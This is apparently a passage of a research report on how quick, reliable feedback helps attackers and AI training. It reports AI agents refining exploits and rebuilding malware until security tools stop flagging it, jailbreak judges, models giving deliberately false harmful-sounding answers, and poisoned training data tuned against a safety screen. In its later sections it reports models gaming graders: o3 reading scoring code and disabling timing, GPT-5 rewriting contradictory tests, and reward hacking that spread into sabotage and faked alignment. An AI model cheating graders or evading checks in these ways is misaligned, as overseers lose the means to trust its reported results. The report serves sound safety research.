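Some of the claims were easy to check automatically. Trying a password shows whether it opens an account, and Claude tested exploits by seeing whether the target sent back a response that only a working exploit would cause. But these tests took place on real systems, where each failure could attract attention. No single test can show whether a stolen document is valuable, because that depends on what is already public and what the attackers' employers want. Anthropic, observing from outside the targets' networks, noticed the sustained activity and closed the attackers' accounts over the following ten days.

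Attackers have since moved more of their work offline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. One Chinese-speaking group had AI agents develop exploits for security products and test them on copies of those products in its own laboratory, revising each exploit until it worked. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

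A Russian espionage group applied the same approach to the risk of detection. Its agents monitored whether security products flagged its malicious software and rebuilt any flagged software until it raised no alarm, which was their signal of success. A group that does this before an attack can reduce the danger of the live search, but it can't rehearse against defenders who watch for unusual behaviour in their own network.

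In January, Heelan was less confident about automating live search, and suggested watching a comparable but lawful job: keeping a company's systems running. Engineers who do this work also can't experiment freely, because one wrong command might delete the company's main database. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated it. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multistep attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses for testing. Researchers can restart a simulation after a mistake, so the result is weaker evidence about defended networks than about technical skill.

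A theft described in Anthropic's September 2026 account provides more direct evidence. After breaking into a software provider, suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, collected login tokens for more than 40 of the provider's corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

ShinyHunters' associates look for any organization with weak defences, so they lose little when they are thrown out of one network. An attacker who wants something from a particular organization has fewer chances. Another group described in the same account found a method that worked against one AI vendor and repeated it with small changes against about 30 AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none of its attempts to reach the model succeeded.

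## Attackers with unreliable, slow or missing feedback

An attacker who gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question can see that the model complied, but may have no way to tell whether the answer is correct. By contrast, someone who tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works. The problem is worst for novices, who have more to gain from the chatbot's help than, say, an experienced chemist, but are less able to spot a bad procedure.

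How much poor feedback matters depends on what the attacker wants. A prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot only needs the model to comply. Someone who wants working instructions has to test them, find a person or program that can check them, or trust the model.

### Judges of compliance

An attacker can check a handful of responses by reading them, but a search that produces thousands needs an automatic judge. Researchers who measure how well a model resists attack need one too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable these judges are by running five attacks on four open models, with 100 harmful requests, and using one judge to flag responses that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 of them, about 22 percent, scored 3 or more, the threshold for harmful, so the judge had wrongly flagged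 the rest.

The researchers then compared the human ratings with the verdicts of four other judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Changing the threshold for flagging a response didn't help. For responses from one Llama model, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Using a panel of judges didn't help either, because for some requests nearly all the judges gave the same verdict and the human raters disagreed with it.

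These errors can change which attack looks strongest. In the paper's main example, an attack that sampled repeatedly, with up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The more tries an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to mark a failed one as a success.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps someone measuring a model's safety, who needs to know whether any response was harmful, but an attacker with ten flagged responses still has to choose one.

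The near-chance result applies to difficult cases. People rated only responses that the first judge had flagged, which left out most plain refusals and any harmful responses the judge had missed. The ratings also measured compliance, so a response that complied with the request counted as harmful even if its instructions would never work. Presumably, fewer than 22 percent of the flagged responses would have been useful in practice.

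Other comparisons have found judges to be more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly marked 5.8 percent of the failed attacks in one set as successes, and 3.9 percent in the other. The second set contained no refusals, which are easy to judge, so a lack of easy cases can't fully explain the earlier near-chance result. The two studies also used different attacks and target models.

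Even a false alarm rate of 3.9 percent is high for a broad search. If one attempt in 1,000 works, the precision formula implies that only about one flag in 40 is real. Weaker judges do worse, even on sets where successes are common. One of the six judges classified 85.5 percent of the second set correctly, but more than a third of its flags were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues found that either of two automated judges can also count more successes than the other. For one attack, a trained classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while a language model acting as judge counted 56. In their experiment with repeated requests, keyword matching counted every request as a success, the classifier 80 percent, the language model half, and one researcher's informal reading about 42 percent. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

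### Compliant but wrong

Correctness is harder to judge than compliance because the judge has to know the subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that telling a good bomb design from a bad one takes expertise, which a language model acting as judge may not have. They avoided the problem by making harmless subjects forbidden. For instance, they trained or instructed models to refuse school mathematics, applied eight known jailbreaks and marked the answers against the key. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

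jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. All the jailbreaks got models to answer mathematics questions they were supposed to refuse, but the resulting loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. An attacker who could see only that the refusals had stopped would have had no reason to prefer an attack that left the model's abilities intact over one that ruined them.

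Those models date from 2024, and the jailbreak tax has since fallen. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7 percent when it could reason at length. The most effective attack got 92 to 100 percent of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers that protect three of the models, and it reduced those models' accuracy by less than 5 percent. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers much worse.

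The tax was higher for work that required more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8 percent on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that required the least. It was 40 percent in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent on a longer task.

These figures also depend on a way of recognizing correct answers that an attacker may not have. For each jailbreak and question set, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and reported the one that scored best against the answer key. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. An attacker has no answer key for the question they care about, so they may get less out of the model than the researchers did.

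A low jailbreak tax still makes recognition less important. If a jailbroken model is right nine times in ten, an attacker who takes its first answer will usually have a correct one. But errors add up over a long procedure. If each of ten steps is independently right 90 percent of the time, the procedure is right only 35 percent of the time, and a novice won't know which step caused a failure.

### False answers that sound harmful

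*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models respond dishonestly to harmful requests, giving answers that sound harmful but are subtly incorrect or otherwise useless in practice. Some do this even when they have other options. The researchers found no apparent cause for the behaviour, which varied unpredictably between models of the same family, but more capable models were better at it.

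The false answers fooled every monitor in the study that used only a model's output. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations detected them reliably, but someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see those activations. The attacker therefore receives a false signal of success, even though nobody designed the model to give one.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used 154 of these answers to test judges. They compared five existing methods with their own, SEAV, which splits a response into steps, searches the web for evidence about each one and checks that the steps are in a workable order. They also ran all six methods on a separate set of responses that people had labelled as successful or failed jailbreaks. The last column of the table gives a rough value of t/f, the detection rate divided by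 the false alarm rate.

| Method | False answers accepted | Human-labelled successes accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 57.8% | 75.9% | 1.3 |
| Plain judge with web search | 57.1% | 76.1% | 1.3 |
| StrongREJECT, which scores answers for detail and conviction | 95.5% | 100.0% | 1.05 |
| JADES | 79.2% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0.9 |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 97.4% | 2.3 |

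Most of the ratios are close to 1, and a flag with a ratio of 1 carries no information. SEAV's approval would roughly double the odds that an answer is real, which helps very little in a search among many attempts. The ratios are approximate because the two columns come from different requests and models. Wu and colleagues also treated answers as false because the models had chosen to answer dishonestly, without checking each one independently, so a few may have been correct by accident.

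JADES shows how much a judge's error rate depends on the kind of failure it evaluates. It accepted only 4 to 6 percent of failures in Mu's comparison, but 79 percent here. The two studies ran it with different language models, which explains part of the gap. The false answers here were also much harder to reject because they were written to look like successes.

Many judges also ignore the order of a procedure. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5 percent of the guides it had accepted in their original order. SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0 percent, but also on 9.6 percent of guides whose new order still worked.

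Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to responses that four collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22 and 51 percent of the samples from three of the collections and none from the fourth. Nobody has established whether SEAV or the original labels were right in the cases where they disagreed. Published counts of successful jailbreaks may include many answers that would be useless to an attacker.

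### Laboratory work as the test

Properly testing a biological procedure means carrying it out, which takes skill, materials and often weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied how much language models help people do this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off.

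Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but few completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with the models making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without, although this could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

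The group with language models was behind at only one stage, the end of a DNA assembly task. Participants in this task had unusually good feedback, because they could send their products for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. But the models often recommended the wrong materials. People who used them placed their first orders sooner than the others, but those orders were correct about as often. Sequencing could show that an attempt had failed, but working out which choice had caused the failure took some understanding of biology.

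Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. The trial did not test this explanation directly. Participants' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth. This fits the explanation, because by the eighth week they had seen what happened when they followed the advice.

The models in the trial are well over a year old and much weaker than current ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves a novice with fewer to catch, so the trial is a poor guide to what people could do with today's models. It does show that unlimited attempts help little when each one takes days. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, enough for only a few attempts at a week-long task.

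### Persuasion

A fundraiser knows within minutes whether someone has given money, and an advertiser can count clicks almost as quickly. Someone running a campaign to change what people will believe next year has to wait a year to find out whether it worked, and then has to separate a small change from the effects of everything else that has happened to those people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured both kinds of effect. In one experiment, participants chatted by text with an AI system or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the professionals by 6.6 pence. About 2,500 conversations were enough to show a clear difference between the two.

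In other experiments, the researchers tried to change people's opinions on British political issues. Five to ten months later, they asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion right after the conversation | Shift after 5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (too small to detect) |

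Even with this many people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's lasting effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Halving that interval would take about four times as many people. To choose between two messages whose lasting effects differ by half a point, a campaign would need a very large sample and most of a year.

A campaign that hides its purpose may get an even fainter signal of success. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

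Attackers could select messages by their immediate effect instead of waiting to measure the lasting one, but the evidence that the first predicts the second is mixed. In the opinion experiments, the AI was ahead of the human persuaders both immediately and months later, so ranking them by immediate effect gave the right order. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. A campaign that wants to change minds may therefore gain nothing by selecting the messages that raise the most money.

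Another possible proxy is the number of checkable claims in a message, which is even faster to measure because it requires no response from the audience. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far different kinds of persuader shifted opinions. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and listeners were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Anyone who selected messages by counting claims would have no reason to discard messages that contained false ones.

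Feedback alone may not make a persuader much better. Elite debaters in the first opinion experiment were not told how persuasive they had been. Before a second round, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, and because people's opinions vary for many reasons, the result of any one conversation is weak evidence of which argument worked.

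### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material that a developer may later use to train a model, in the hope of making that model misbehave. An outside attacker usually can't see whether the developer collected the material, whether a filter removed it or how it affected training. The attacker may get no evidence until the developer releases the model, perhaps months later.

Even then, a failure is hard to interpret. If the released model behaves normally, the developer may never have collected the material, may have filtered it out, or may have trained on it without any effect. Each explanation calls for a different change of plan. If the developer releases two models a year, an attacker who revises the material after each release gets only two rounds of feedback a year. The attacker can plant many pieces of material at once, but if the model misbehaves, they may not know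 which piece was responsible.

An attacker who can practise on substitutes for the developer's filters and model can run a fast offline search instead of waiting months for feedback. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues let Claude practise against a safety screen, and with enough attempts it produced training data that passed the screen and still made a small research model misaligned. The results of such practice are useful only if the developer's real filters and model respond in the same way.

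### Substitutes for the missing signal

These cases might suggest that, outside software, greater search breadth will help attackers little unless they can get the missing signal from somewhere else, such as a simulator, a hired expert or a better judge.

A simulator would be most useful where the real test is slow. In software, a copy of the target program is a nearly perfect simulator, but biology has no equivalent for a complete laboratory procedure. Written tests are a poor substitute. By 2025 the leading models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, but access to them did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the work in Hong and colleagues' trial. A simulation of a single step could be more accurate, and the trial provides no evidence against this.

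In persuasion, a paid panel of strangers can serve as a simulator. A campaign could test messages on a panel much as Hackenburg and colleagues tested their persuaders, and get results the same day. But their participants were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which is more attention than most people give to a political message. The campaign would also measure only the immediate effect and would have to guess at the lasting one.

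Hired people can judge compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used outside workers who had passed a ten-question quiz, and when the researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' ratings, they agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. There is less evidence that experts can judge whether a procedure will work without trying it. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of the novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with language models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. However, experts may be much better at finding a mistake in written instructions, which is a different task from predicting how many novices will succeed.

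An attacker planning a serious crime also takes a risk by hiring an expert, who may report them. An expert who is willing to help and able to correct the model could probably supply much of the knowledge directly, so the attacker would gain less from searching through the model's answers.

Judges are the substitute most likely to improve quickly, because safety researchers need better ones too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate judge could give attackers better feedback on which answers are usable. Their method costs about 20 cents per response, so checking 10,000 responses would cost about $2,000. Using a different language model and search service reduced the share of false answers the method accepted from 42.2 to 18.2 percent.

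That is still far too high for finding a rare success, and some of the remaining errors will be hard to remove. SEAV accepts a step as correct only if it can find sources that support it. This works best for information that is already public, which an attacker could have found without the model. If a model produced something new, a judge like this would have little to check it against, and the attacker would again have to test it in the real world. SEAV can also pass instructions that are correct but too vague to follow. In a follow-up check of 553 responses, another model classified only about 60 percent of the responses it had marked relevant as detailed enough to be useful.

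## AI training and AI agents: rewards, graders and visible tests

An attacker who plants bad training data may wait months for a sign that it worked. The developer who trains the model can score each of its answers within seconds, and may score millions of answers. Training is therefore a very broad search with very fast feedback, and it can find exploits that nobody was looking for.

Training an AI agent involves two searchers that receive different signals. The first is the training process, which gets a reward for each of the model's attempts and uses it to adjust the model. The second is the model itself as it works on a task. It might write a program, run it and revise it several times, using whatever its environment shows it, such as error messages or test results, but it may never see the reward.

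Once training ends, only the model's own search continues. METR, an organization that tests AI models, makes this distinction in its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). A model earns no reward for its score on METR's tests, so METR treats cheating there as evidence of a habit learned in training, when cheating raised the model's reward.

### How a reward selects

Suppose that a model gives answer y to a task with probability π(y), and that the grader gives this answer the reward R(y). The average reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that raises this average fastest. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient and write it ∇. Four steps give a formula for it:

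1. The reward for a given answer does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient of the average reward is the sum of R(y)∇π(y).
2. Because ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this sum equals E(R ∇log π), where E is an average over the answers the model gives. The training process can estimate it from a sample of answers.
3. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, which means that E(∇log π) = 0.
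4. With that average at zero, E(R ∇log π) is the covariance of R and ∇log π, so

expected update = Cov(R, ∇log π)

multiplied by whatever step size the developer has chosen. For each answer, ∇log π is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that answer more likely. The model therefore moves towards answers that earn more than average, just as a trait spreads under the Price equation if it covaries with fitness. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) derives a similar formula for a complete step of one training method, with the gain in average reward again proportional to a covariance.

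The simplest example has two answers, one right and one wrong, and a single parameter, the log-odds of giving the right one. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, ∇log π is 0.9 for the right answer and −0.1 for the wrong one. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the covariance between reward and ∇log π is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so training makes the right answer more likely. If the grader gives both answers a 1, the covariance is zero, and so is the expected update.

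Subtracting the same number, called a baseline, from every reward does not change the covariance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a baseline for a penalty, since a baseline affects only how much the estimated update varies between samples.

### Eight attempts at one task

One common method takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the workhorse of current training on problems with checkable answers. It gives each attempt a weight called its advantage:

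advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight score 0, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

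| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Relative strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weigh | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none to weigh | 0 |

The last column is the standard deviation, which Bay and Yearick prove sets the strength of the update. The direction of the update is the difference between the average success and the average failure, so a group without both successes and failures contributes nothing.

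A success's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes in its group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this gives disproportionate weight to a correct answer when most of the group is wrong. The formula uses only the rewards, so a lone success among seven failures gets +2.65 whether it came from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a grader's mistake.

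Coverage matters in training too, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts unless at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, only about 8 percent of groups of eight contain a success. Using solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Harder problems need larger groups. For a problem the model solves half of the time, 11 attempts give 95 percent of the update from an unlimited group, but a problem it solves 5 percent of the time needs 69.

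*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a model's relative performance during training tended to be lower when it had more problems with no correct attempts (a correlation of −0.86). Part of this correlation may arise because weaker models fail more often.

Developers can use other methods to train on a group of answers that all fail. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Eight failures then make those eight answers less likely but, like the bank-card thief's rejected codes, don't show which answer is right. *EmoGavel* (2026) describes a system that adds the correct answer to the group when every answer to a two-way choice is wrong. This works only because the developers already know the correct answer, so the model learns from a demonstration instead of finding it by search.

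### Why fooling the grader counts as success

An attacker who acts on a false alarm soon discovers that the exploit doesn't work, but training has no such later test. An answer's correctness affects the update only through the reward. The developer would call a wrong answer that earns a reward of 1 a false alarm, but training reinforces it just as it would a right answer.

Training can also raise the false alarm rate. If a search only collects more attempts from the same generator, the recognizer wrongly accepts about the same share of failures. But training changes the generator to produce more of whatever the grader accepted, including failures accepted by mistake.

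Suppose a programming task is too hard for a model to solve, but one attempt in 1,000 exploits a gap in the tests. More than 99 percent of groups of eight contain only failures and have no effect. Nearly all the others contain one cheat, with an advantage of +2.65, and seven honest failures, each with an advantage of −0.38. Every update from this task therefore makes cheating more likely. Once one attempt in ten is a cheat, 57 percent of groups contain at least one, and the rate of cheating rises much faster.

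If the model could solve the task honestly one time in ten, honest solutions would earn about 100 times as much of the reward as cheating, at least at first. Training is most likely to reinforce an exploit on tasks where honest success is rare, including any that a developer has accidentally made impossible. Better tests help, but Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against imperfect tests may learn to exploit their weaknesses.

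METR suggests that developers who catch a model cheating should fix the scoring function instead of penalizing the model. A penalty makes the cheating detector part of the grader, so cheating that the detector misses still earns the full reward.

### Five kinds of recognizer

The danger depends on what decides which attempts the process reinforces or keeps.

| Process | What does the selecting | How a bad attempt can pass |
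|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable rewards | A program that compares answers or runs tests | It exploits a gap in the tests |
| Training with a reward model | A model trained to predict people's judgements | It has a feature that the reward model overrates |
| Training with human raters | A person | It contains a mistake that the person can't spot |
| Imitation of text | People, before training begins | It is already in the text |
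| Evolutionary search | A program that scores each candidate | It exploits a loophole in the scoring |

Checkable rewards come closest to the crash checks that fuzzers use. For training models in security work, *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) recommends running the input that the model submits to see whether it triggers a flaw. Brumley prefers this to a judge because models readily claim to have broken into a program without demonstrating it. Such checks also work on a large scale. Brumley, the chief AI officer of the security company Bugcrowd, reports supplying some partners with up to 10,000 training environments a month.

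An exact check can still miss successes if the developer's list of right answers is incomplete. Brumley reports that half of the hand-prepared programs in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, contained vulnerabilities that their designers didn't know about. A grader that accepts only the intended flaw would give a model no reward for finding one of these unknown vulnerabilities.

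Reward models and human raters can grade work that no program can check, such as an essay, but they make more mistakes. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often a judge's random errors give an answer the wrong sign, so that training discourages a good answer or encourages a bad one. By its formula, if the errors are as large as the real differences between answers, an answer one standard deviation above the average of its group of eight gets the wrong sign about 14 percent of the time. Most answers are closer to the average than this and get the wrong sign more often.

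Random grading errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but training will reinforce a consistent error if the model's answers vary in the trait that the error favors. If raters prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, confident answers earn more reward and the model becomes more confident. METR expects something like reward hacking in any training of this kind, because a model can increase its reward by convincing the judge that an answer is good instead of doing what the user wanted.

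Imitation doesn't involve recognizing success during training. *PPO-CMA* (2018) describes reward-based training as fitting a model to examples weighted by their advantage. Plain imitation gives every example the same weight, so a model that learns from two published exploits, one that works and one that doesn't, will copy both equally readily. Any selection happened earlier, when people decided what to write, publish and collect. Some developers combine the two methods by training a model to imitate its own attempts that passed a test, so the model also learns to copy any attempts that the test passed by mistake.

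Evolutionary search can leave the language model as it is and select among the programs it writes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used a system of this kind, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to look for mathematical objects such as efficient packings of shapes. It usually worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote altered versions of some of the best programs so far.
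2. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a good object.
3. An evaluator, usually a piece of ordinary code, scored the best object each program found.
4. The higher-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round.

So a single call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems and matched it on another 36. On one simple problem, the least expensive way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars. With an accurate and fast evaluator, a broad search could make up for a weaker generator, although the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem.

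The researchers also saw what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator. Some problems require a condition to hold at infinitely many points, such as a function being positive everywhere, but a program may check only some of those points. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number, so it would pass a check at whole numbers even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes appeared when the evaluator relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

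The design of the evaluator also affected the search. One problem asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. A count of touching cylinders gives no credit for a near miss, so Georgiev and colleagues based the score on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful.

A mathematician who suspects a loophole can examine the winning object, and in one case the researchers had another AI system write a formal proof that a computer could check. A false success in this kind of search wastes a run, but in training it changes the model, and nobody may ever look at the attempt that caused the change.

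### What a reward cannot select

If two kinds of behaviour always earn the same reward, the covariance favours neither. In Brumley's example from security training, a program has several vulnerabilities and every crash earns the same reward, so a model can keep finding the easiest one and never learn to look for the others.

Brumley proposes asking the model for all the program's vulnerabilities. The grader runs every input the model submits, groups those that trigger the same flaw, and scores the model on how many different flaws it found and how many of its submissions were valid. Brumley also describes ExploitBench, a test that divides exploitation into 16 levels. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 of 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component and got full control with 30 of them, while Google's Gemini triggered about half and never got full control. A grader that checked only whether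 the model triggered the flaw would make Gemini look about half as capable as Mythos, and would not reward either model for going further.

The same reasoning applies to how a model would behave in situations that never come up in training. Suppose a model would sabotage a project if it had access to a certain system, but no training task provides that access. The sabotage never occurs during training, so no reward can depend on it, and training can't select for or against it.

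However, a model can still acquire behaviour that no reward selected. The same parameters affect what it does in many situations, so an update for one task can change its behaviour in others. For a small step of size η, the change in the log-probability of some behaviour b elsewhere is approximately

η × ∇log π(b) · Cov(R, ∇log π)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This is zero only if the parameter changes that would encourage b have nothing in common, on balance, with those that the reward produced. There is no general reason to expect that.

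Experiments have found such side effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that knew ways to cheat learned to use them in real programming training environments. Under some conditions, these models also deceived people, attempted sabotage, and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the graders had rewarded only the cheating. Also that year, Taylor and colleagues found that training models to cheat in low-stakes ways led to new forms of cheating, and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

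This process does not make the side effects effective. A model that develops a tendency to sabotage from cheating on programming tests gets no feedback on whether its sabotage would work, except where sabotage requires the same skills as its ordinary tasks.

### Agents that can see the test

A model can search for an exploit much more easily if it can see how the grader works. METR found that o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where o3 could read the entire scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one of these tasks it eventually cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for example, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

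METR suggests that seeing the scoring function may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it and made doing so easier. But the tasks with visible scoring may also have been harder, and they used different software to connect the model to its tools. METR also thinks it may have missed many cases of cheating.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the cheating. After o3 produced one of its plans to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat had almost no effect.

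*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested the effect of visibility more directly. The researchers altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. A test might require a function to return 5 when the instructions called for 4, or require both answers at once. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. Any program that passed had therefore violated the instructions, which made the tests a nearly perfect way to recognize cheating.

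On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when one expected answer was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote programs that treated the tested cases specially or redefined when two values were equal.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Honest programmers and cheats both use tests to find out whether an attempt has worked. When the researchers let the models read the tests but not change them, performance on those tasks recovered. Read-only access worked best against models like Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop other ways of cheating.

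The researchers also varied the instructions and the feedback. All of the results in this table come from tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
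| Option to stop and report a faulty task | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions, with feedback on failures | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Feedback on failed submissions helped honest work about as much as it helped cheating, raising the average success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent. Letting models report a faulty task worked well against cheating by the OpenAI models without taking away any feedback, but it made much less difference to Opus 4.1. Access to a success signal evidently explains only part of how often a model cheats.

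Models were more likely to cheat on the altered version of a task if the original was easy, although the researchers had expected more cheating on harder tasks. They suggest that even cheating on a large project may require an agent to spend time understanding the code.

A grader can also use hidden tests to catch programs that work only on the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for cheating by programming agents, found that a judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases and that adding hidden tests helped very little. Judges did worse in Zhong and colleagues' experiments on large projects, catching 42 to 65 percent of the cheating. They missed some programs because the model had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions.

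Hidden answers may also be available elsewhere. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15 percent.

### Agents that went looking for the grader

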